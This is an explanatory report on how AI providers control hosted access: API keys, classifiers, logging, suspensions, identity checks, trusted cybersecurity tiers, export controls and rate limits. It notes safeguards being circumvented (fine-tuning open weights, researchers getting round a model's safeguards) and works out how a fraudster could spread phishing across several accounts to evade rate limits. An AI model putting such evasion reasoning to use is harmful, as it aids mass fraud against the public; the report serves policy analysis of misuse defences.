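# Central access licensing for AI services: rate limits, prohibited uses and legal action against misuse

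## What central access licensing is and where the idea came from

Under central access licensing, a company lets people use its artificial intelligence (AI) system on the company's own computers, subject to conditions, without giving them a copy. ChatGPT works this way. The term comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, governments and others might use AI to cause harm. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so people at both companies, which now sell AI in this form, knew of the idea early.

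The proposal takes up less than two pages in an appendix of questions for further research. It appears alongside two other ways of being less than fully open: assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, and sharing hazardous capabilities only with trusted groups. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is favourable or hostile) through central access, and Brundage and colleagues did not claim to have invented it. They added the argument that this ordinary way of selling software could also serve as a defence against misuse.

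They made four claims for it:

- The code stays with the provider. Everyone can use the capability while the technique behind it stays away from bad actors, and also, they conceded, from well-intentioned researchers.
- The provider can limit the speed of use, which may prevent some harms that depend on large scale.
- The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms, "allowing clear legal recourse" against a customer who breaks them.
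- The provider can put constraints on each use that make a large attack uneconomic.

The claim about cost draws on old proposals against junk email. In 1993 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested making a sender's computer do a small calculation for every message, as a kind of tax. To see why that might work, suppose each message cost one cent. Someone who sends 30 a day would pay 30 cents, but a spammer who sends ten million would pay $100,000 and would have to take more than that from victims to make a profit. Brundage and colleagues were thinking of automated spear phishing, in which software tailors a fraudulent message to each victim. They also cited a 2004 criticism by Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, who argued that a calculation long enough to stop spammers would hurt many legitimate senders too.

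Rate limits and charges work only while the code stays with the provider, which cannot slow down or bill someone who runs a private copy. A licence can still bind someone who holds a copy, but legal action is harder because the provider would rarely learn of a breach.

The proposal came with two warnings. Users might reconstruct the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and providers or their rogue employees might abuse the power that central access gives them. Some workshop participants thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

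The proposal left several questions open. How well can a provider detect malicious use, and how can users tell whether the provider itself is malicious? Is the scheme technically, legally and politically feasible, and who would object to it? How effectively can someone reconstruct the system by querying it, and how much would query limits hinder other users? Is the technology gap wide enough to stop people without access from developing the capability themselves? In 2018 there was little evidence on any of these questions.

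### Weights, APIs, keys and tokens

Brundage and colleagues wrote of "code", but the more important part of a present-day language model is its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the weight files and strong enough computers can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of such models, explains that the developer cannot recall the weights after release, and that users can get past the built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own.

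With hosted access, the model's weights stay on computers that the provider owns or rents, and users reach the model over the internet. People use a website or an app, while software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Each API request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, customers must not share their keys or leave them where outsiders can read them, and a revoked key stops working within a few seconds.

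Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers measure and bill use by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, listed a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, or two dollars per million. A hosted model can therefore be very cheap to use in bulk, which could make it harder to deter attacks through cost.

### One request, from sign-up to lawsuit

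Anthropic and OpenAI document their systems closely enough for an outsider to follow a request through them. Take a developer who wants to build a program that checks other software for security holes. In late 2026 the path runs roughly like this:

1. The developer opens an account with the provider and creates an API key. Anthropic's *API overview* lists both as prerequisites, and Anthropic serves only certain countries and regions. Admission is the provider's chance to turn people away or to ask who they are.
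2. To get the account, the developer accepts the terms of service and, with them, the usage policy, which is the provider's list of forbidden and restricted uses. The terms have no technical effect at this point. They matter later, when the provider needs a ground for closing the account or going to court.
3. The program sends its request: the name of a model, the text of the question and the key. The provider finds the account from the key and applies the rate limit. Anthropic caps requests per minute, tokens per minute and spending per month, and it places each customer on a tier automatically. It gives two purposes for the caps, to "prevent misuse and manage capacity", and an outsider cannot tell which of them sets the numbers.
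4. A classifier, an automatic filter, scores the request for signs of prohibited use. In a sample from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request of 412 tokens brings back an empty answer, the category "cyber" and a note that the request could enable cyber harm. The filter can also cut an answer off halfway. Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger it, which is bad news for this particular developer. OpenAI runs an extra check on some biology and cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users to expect a delay or, sometimes, no answer.
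5. If the request passes, the model writes its answer, and the provider returns it with a unique request number and the identity of the account. The provider also keeps a log. By default OpenAI stores prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people. Some approved customers can keep their content out of these logs, and they take on responsibility for their users' conduct in exchange.
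6. Repeated trouble leads to suspension. For its GPT-5 model OpenAI describes a sequence: an organisation whose requests keep reaching high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if it carries on past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. A business that attaches an identifier to each of its own users may lose only the offending user.
7. Last comes the lawsuit. The provider can sue for breach of the terms that the customer accepted at sign-up, with the account records and logs as evidence. The 30-day default puts some pressure on the timing. A provider that notices an abuse two months late may find the text gone, unless it had already set those logs aside.

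The log is important even though it comes near the end of the list. Without it, the provider would have little evidence to use when deciding whom to suspend or to present in court.

### From proposal to practice

For large language models, the turning point was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying the risks between stages. This slowed the model's spread, but OpenAI had no control over any version once it was out. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, most organisations would find the models too large and expensive to run, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do after an open release. Because both commercial and safety reasons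 favoured an API, the choice reveals little about how much safety counted.

The first version was strict. Developers had to request access to a private test phase, and OpenAI reviewed every program built on GPT-3 before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky it was, who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They looked most closely at programs that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. OpenAI cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, OpenAI (2020) reported that the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications. The Microsoft licence was a conventional deal with a single partner, separate from the access offered to developers generally.

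In under three years, OpenAI moved most of the work from manual review to monitoring. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up immediately (OpenAI, 2021). In March 2023 it also stopped reviewing applications before launch, saying that its automated monitoring had improved. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications.

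Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2018 report, had by then joined OpenAI and was also the first author of its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse it found was more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of answers to make it harder to write long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations. This is early evidence on whether a provider can recognise malicious use, but it covers only the people OpenAI caught, and the number it missed is unknown.

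Around the same time, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out a theory of the practice. It described a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to stop the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, and the developer can build them into the model or into the procedure around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model to make medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. To protect the use controls, the developer also limits modification and reproduction by withholding the weights, securing its servers and capping the number of queries.

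Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool. A developer who shares only part of the information cannot give users enough for good uses but too little for bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate text with what was published, but those who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction. A developer can avoid this problem by letting people use the tool without giving them the information, and so allow some uses and not others, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms in a building.

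Structured access is broader than the 2018 proposal in that it also covers software on a user's own device, although Shevlane thought hosting was far better suited to the purpose. It is narrower in that Shevlane set aside licences and other legal methods, along with the 2018 proposal's claim about legal recourse.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable and fully open. Hosted access here means services such as the image generator Midjourney, where people type a request and get a result. An API also lets outsiders study and build on a model, while the provider can still track users and limit their rate of use. The provider keeps the weights at both levels, so hosted access in the broader sense includes both. Towards the open end, outside researchers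 can examine more and power is less concentrated, but the developer has less control over risks. A model can also become more open against its developer's will. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image model Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Solaiman found that large companies were already keeping their more powerful language models relatively closed. The strongest models are still closed, and the public now uses them through hosted access. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In skills useful for cyberattack and defence, the lag was six to seven months by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, as reported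 in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). People without access can therefore mostly get the same capability by waiting less than a year, whereas the 2018 question about the technology gap assumed they would have to develop it themselves.

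## Who gets access: accounts, identity checks and restricted tiers

A provider's controls apply to accounts. If each account may send 50 requests a minute, someone with ten accounts can send 500. Someone the provider bans can return within the hour under another email address. A lawsuit also achieves little if the provider cannot name the defendant. Limits, bans and contract terms therefore work only if a second account is hard to get, which depends on the checks made when an account is opened.

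Even a strict identity check covers only the people who go through it. Some outsiders use API keys stolen from honest customers, and some companies that copy models open fraudulent accounts in bulk. Strict checks also drive away customers, so providers ask little of ordinary users and much more of those who want access to hazardous capabilities.

### Ordinary accounts

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals, creating an Anthropic account is free and needs no billing details. Paid plans and the API require a payment method. A payment card works as a simple identity check because the bank that issued it had to identify its customer, but the check fails if the card is stolen.

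Anthropic now asks some users of Claude, its family of models, to verify their identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during what the company calls routine integrity checks. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, so a picture of someone else's passport should not be enough. A good forgery might pass, and a user who fails gets several attempts. The check also cannot catch an accomplice who verifies with a genuine passport and then hands over the account. Outsiders do not know how often forgeries pass or accomplices hand over verified accounts.

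TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were more worried about their own data. Anthropic says that it does not train models on the data and that Persona, the company that runs the check, holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view the records in Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic keeps no copies. Keeping the images in one place lowers the risk of a leak but does not remove it. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, so Anthropic slightly overstates when it says the data are used only to confirm identity.

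Even after a user passes an identity check, Anthropic may ban them for having signed up from an unsupported location. OpenAI does not offer its security programme in every region. Both restrictions exclude honest researchers along with state hackers, though the hackers are more likely to have a front company elsewhere. Location checks are also unreliable. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a user can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. A passport shows its holder's nationality but not where they are.

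When Anthropic decides which organisations may join its security programme, it considers, among other things, the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to give up its access, according to the October version of the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

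### Approval for a single feature

A provider can also leave most of a service open and vet only the customers who want one sensitive function. Google limited who could use face recognition in its image-analysis service, and the function worked only on a particular set of celebrities, as Shevlane described. In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply to use face recognition on its Azure cloud, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. Shevlane compared such controls to how DNA synthesis laboratories screen customers' orders.

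Face recognition is easy to separate from the rest of an image service, but security skill in a language model is not. Anthropic attributes its Mythos models' strength in cybersecurity to their general ability to understand and modify complex software, so it cannot sell the programming ability without the hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI instead apply safeguards, including classifiers, to the whole model and relax them for approved customers.

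### Trusted access for security and biology

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. They serve people such as penetration testers and red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Much of this work involves writing exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a weakness. In late 2026 the two programmes had these tiers:

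| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a weakness is real | Identity or business check, login with more than a password |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, exploit writing | Proof of a track record, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
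| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices and a review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | For individuals: identity check, minimum age of 18, paid plan, physical security key |
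| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit writing, use of specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without such evidence can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. This partly answers the objection that such programmes favour large companies, though a firm founded six months ago still has to wait. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register, and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. Checking at the source makes false documents harder to use, because a forger would have to alter the register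 too.

Reviews of Defense Access applications should take two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but demand has slowed reviews, and Specialized Access has no target. Applicants who don't qualify can reapply after seven days and can still use the public models, which handle routine work such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own work, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. If that permission is for a managed service, the clients receive finished reports but do not prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders. Without such rules, an approved firm could pass the capability on to people nobody had checked.

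Vetted accounts are a target for theft, so both companies also regulate how members log in. OpenAI has required individual members to use a physical security key since 1 October 2026. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting API keys from them.

When organisations accept OpenAI's addendum, their answers on the application form also become part of their agreement with OpenAI. A company that lied about its work would therefore probably be in breach from the first day, and OpenAI would know its identity if it decided to sue.

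These checks can also wrongly exclude honest users. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its own verification process, then apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would be accepted. One of them wrote in the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that their second application was rejected and that support staff then could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy that support can neither override a verification decision nor explain the checks behind it. The policy prevents impostors from persuading support staff to let them in, but it leaves wrongly rejected users with little recourse.

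OpenAI offers access to advanced biology tools through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before relaxing its safeguards, which it admits hinder some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic has its own Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's general subscription plan for scientists, described in *Expanding support for scientists*, requires a principal investigator (the senior researcher who runs a laboratory) or someone of equivalent rank to register the lab. The plan keeps some limits on biology and chemistry.

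The main political objection is that private companies now choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Published criteria weaken the objection a little, but Anthropic alone decides what violates its policies and whether to narrow or withdraw access in response.

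### A restricted release: Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are a clear example of a provider withholding a model and then gradually widening access. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but did not release it to the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

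On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. A successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A small company, or the tax office of a poor country, would rarely qualify on that basis, however badly it needed the help. Anthropic's best reply is that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, so people there benefit when the partners fix their software. By 2 June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described the new bottleneck as checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

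In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as the new restricted version, Mythos 5, but with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly access had expanded from a handful of trusted organisations to the general public. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before, so the work was presumably well advanced, but outsiders had to trust its judgement on when the safeguards were ready.

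Three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access resumed on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its other Glasswing partners.

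Anthropic could have gone on serving Americans if it had recorded each user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on their users' nationality. The episode therefore gives providers a commercial reason to collect passports from ordinary customers, which the privacy critics fear.

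Access then widened again. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised $35 million in credits for open-source security and an expansion of the company's verification programme. On 6 October Anthropic introduced the three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

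In seven months, access widened from about 50 organisations to any individual who has a paid plan, passes an identity check and can describe suitable security work. However, individuals get the tier with the most safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so the defenders' head start may be short.

### Checking who rents the chips

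Identity checks on accounts don't cover people who download an open-weight model or train their own. Those people still need computing power, which they often rent from a cloud company. US officials have therefore tried to impose know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, on companies that sell or rent out chips.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. A year later its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used the *AI Diffusion Rule* to add guidance that cloud companies should be wary when a customer based outside a list of favoured countries wanted help training a powerful model, because the weights might then be exported without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced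 Computing Commodities* eased exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also required know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Renting had been a way round the export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounted. BIS (2026) announced a new rule to close this route, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) set out how it works:

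- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
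- To show that it did not know, the supplier must keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide them, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it sells.
- The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that later begins to serve such a company above the threshold needs authorisation, and one that already does so has 90 days to get a licence.

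A company cannot stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres for a single training run, because BIS adds together centres that share computing resources or workloads. The threshold is too high to affect most criminals, since running an open-weight model for fraud takes far fewer than 750 chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian data centre firm may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor nearby can import without one.

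Its legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently believing it needed one. BIS now also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim National Law Review mocked as a surprise to companies that had followed the law as BIS enforced it.

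### Regulators as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria for their own tiers and judge most applicants themselves. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give much of that work to public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to publish common criteria. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers small models with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may use them anonymously, and their weights can be open.
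- **AI for Exploration** covers research and business use below the frontier. Users register and identify themselves, and the conditions tighten as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations get access, for approved purposes, and the operator logs their use and can revoke it.

A regulator would give each system a tier on four scales: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and declared use together with demonstrated safety (S). The system then takes the highest of the four results:

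T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A homework tutor built on a frontier model would be in tier 1 by purpose but tier 3 by capability, and the scheme places it in tier 3. Toh and Jain intend this, because otherwise a developer could escape the controls by calling its product educational. But the public already uses frontier models for homework and much else, and read literally, the scheme would restrict those models to vetted organisations. Its effect depends largely on whether a regulator scores the bare model or the model with its safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and only the safeguards make it reasonable to sell Fable to the public. Toh and Jain let good safeguards widen access within a tier, but they do not clearly allow safeguards to move a system to a lower tier.

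They also cap how broad access may be. The cap falls as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and reaches zero at a level of capability that nobody should build. Their equations give the direction of each effect but leave the numbers to the regulator, who must still decide where one tier ends and the next begins.

Government control can also be unpredictable. The June export order cut off every user's access to two models for more than two weeks. Afterwards, Anthropic called for a durable and transparent process, written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. Toh and Jain want something similar. They concede that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and need regulators to cooperate across borders. They expect it to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but not to stop it, because some developers would still publish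 their weights.

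## Rate limits, spending caps and the cost of large-scale misuse

Once someone has an account, the provider's next control is to cap their requests, tokens and spending. In the 2018 proposal, such caps were meant to prevent large-scale misuse. Whether they do depends mostly on how high providers set them and how many answers an attacker needs.

### How a rate limit works

Anthropic limits requests with a method called the token bucket, according to its developer help page *Rate limits*. The tokens here are permits to send a request, not the words a model reads. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits. New permits arrive at a steady rate r, and any that do not fit are lost. Each request uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the provider refuses requests until another permit arrives.

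This puts a ceiling on what an account can do. At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most B permits, and at most rT more arrive before the period ends. The number of requests N therefore satisfies

N ≤ B + rT

With a bucket of 60 permits that refills at one per second, an account that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and up to 120 in the first minute. Its ceiling over a whole day is 86,460, so the initial burst adds little to the total. The bucket size B limits how sudden the use can be, while the refill rate r limits the volume over days and weeks, which is what matters for mass misuse. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one per second, which is equivalent to a very small bucket.

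A limit on tokens works the same way, except that a long request uses more permits than a short one. Anthropic estimates the length of the input when a request arrives, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts the output as the model produces it. It does not count input that it has recently processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions that a customer sends with every request. If 80% of a customer's input is already stored, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total.

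Google also limits how much an account can spend in any ten-minute period. The Chinese company DeepSeek caps the number of requests an account can have running at once, at 2,500 for one model and 500 for another, according to its *Rate Limit & Isolation*. How many requests that allows per minute depends on how long each answer takes. If each took ten seconds, an account running 2,500 at once could make 15,000 a minute.

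### Published limits and their purposes

The table gives the lowest and highest standard paid tiers at three American providers. Anthropic's rates are for Claude Opus 5.5, and those in OpenAI's *Rate limits* are for its Astra models, both as of late November 2026. Google's figures date from July. Google also limits requests and tokens per minute, but shows those numbers only to account holders.

| Provider and tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly spending cap | Rate limit |
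|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $500 | Per minute: 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens, 400,000 output tokens |
| Anthropic, Scale | Same | $200,000 | Per minute: 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens, 2 million output tokens |
| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | Per minute: 5,000 requests, 1 million tokens |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | Per minute: 15,000 requests, 40 million tokens |
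| Google, Tier 1 | Linked billing account | $250 | $10 of use per ten minutes |
| Google, Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 of use per ten minutes |

New Anthropic customers may start on an evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise as the customer builds up a history. Anthropic describes the low starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

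OpenAI says its limits protect against abuse, give everyone fair access and manage the load on its computers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it, which is an attack on OpenAI's own service. A fraudster generating 20 letters a minute would not overload it. Google gives similar reasons and adds that its spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges.

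Providers raise a customer's limits automatically as the customer pays more. At OpenAI, someone who has bought $500 of credit may spend up to $200,000 a month. Past payments show that a customer can pay, but they are weak evidence of what the customer does with the answers. This suggests that providers set the limits more to manage computing capacity and avoid unpaid bills than to prevent misuse. Every answer takes up time on scarce, expensive chips, and a customer who could fill them all would leave everyone else waiting.

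Anthropic sets lower token limits for its Fable 5 models than for Opus 5.5. In the lowest standard tier, they are a quarter as high. Fable is more capable, so the lower limits could be meant to reduce misuse, but it is presumably also more expensive to run.

OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic grows. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute, the company advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million tokens a minute takes more than two hours. The rule is meant to protect the servers, but it might also slow down a thief who took over a large customer's account.

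### A million phishing messages

Suppose a provider allows each account 50 requests a minute, and a fraudster uses one request for each phishing message. One account needs 20,000 minutes, or just under 14 days, to write a million messages. Ten accounts need 1.4 days. In general, N messages spread over k accounts take N/(kr) minutes, where r is the limit per minute for each account, so a fraudster can offset a halved limit by doubling the number of accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider controls who can open accounts.

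Determined groups get hold of several accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which the company banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units working for Iran's security agencies. Creating extra API keys within one account does not raise an attacker's limits, because all four providers apply their limits at a higher level than the key.

Real limits are much looser than 50 messages a minute. If each message takes 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the cap of 400,000 output tokens a minute on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would allow about 1,300 messages a minute. A single account could then send a million messages in 12 and a half hours without reaching the cap of 4,000 requests a minute.

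For a small account, the spending cap may be the tighter control. Rapidevelopers' *Gemini 2.5 Pro API Rate Limits, Pricing & Performance (July 2026)* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper and older models, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, each message costs about $0.0009 and a million cost $900. A Tier 1 customer who spent as fast as Google allows would reach the $250 monthly cap in a little over four hours, after about 280,000 messages. Tier 2's $2,000 cap would cover the whole campaign, but a customer must first pay Google $100 and wait three days from the first payment. Google's limits would therefore delay this fraudster by days, and the payments would leave a record that is useful to investigators if the card is genuine.

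Slowing abuse helps if the provider uses the extra time to detect it. At 50 messages a minute, an account caught after one day has written 72,000 messages. At 1,300 a minute, it would have written a million in less than a day.

A provider's limits also cannot single out one bad user among the customers of a downstream developer (a business that builds its own product on the provider's model), because the provider sees their combined use as one account's activity. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it. It also suggests reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers. If a developer has obtained a higher cap and labels its requests by user, DeepSeek itself limits each user separately.

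### Harms that need many answers and harms that need one

Each message in a spam or mass fraud campaign does a little damage. If every answer does harm h, an account with burst allowance B and refill rate r can do at most h(B + rT) in time T, and halving the refill rate roughly halves that maximum. This bound is no use when one answer can do great harm. Someone who needs a working exploit for a widely used program, or the missing step in making a toxin, could get it under a limit of one request a day. Only admission checks, classifiers or the model's refusal can stop that person.

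Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, list rate limits among the measures against "at-scale abuse". They also warn that restricting AI can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, an unfavourable "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Rate limits have this problem because honest customers also want high volumes. Anthropic's batch service, for work that can wait, lets customers on even the lowest standard tier queue up to 200,000 requests. If a provider only counts tokens, a hospital summarising old records may look much the same as a fraudster writing letters.

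Some very large-scale harms also need few answers from a model. In one case Anthropic reported in September 2026, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secret keys that programmers had left in the code. The search ran on ten rented cloud machines with an existing scanning tool, so a cap on requests to the model would have barely slowed it.

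In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The work was ordinary software engineering spread over many sessions, and it fit within a typical developer's usage limits. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform because it runs on the intelligence service's own computers with local models.

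Cases like these may be common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Writing a tool may take few requests, and the attacker can then run it any number of times without the model.

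### Speed and the 2025 espionage campaign

AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a long task step by step with little supervision. Rate limits might seem more useful against agents because an agent can send requests far faster than a person can type. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack using agents.

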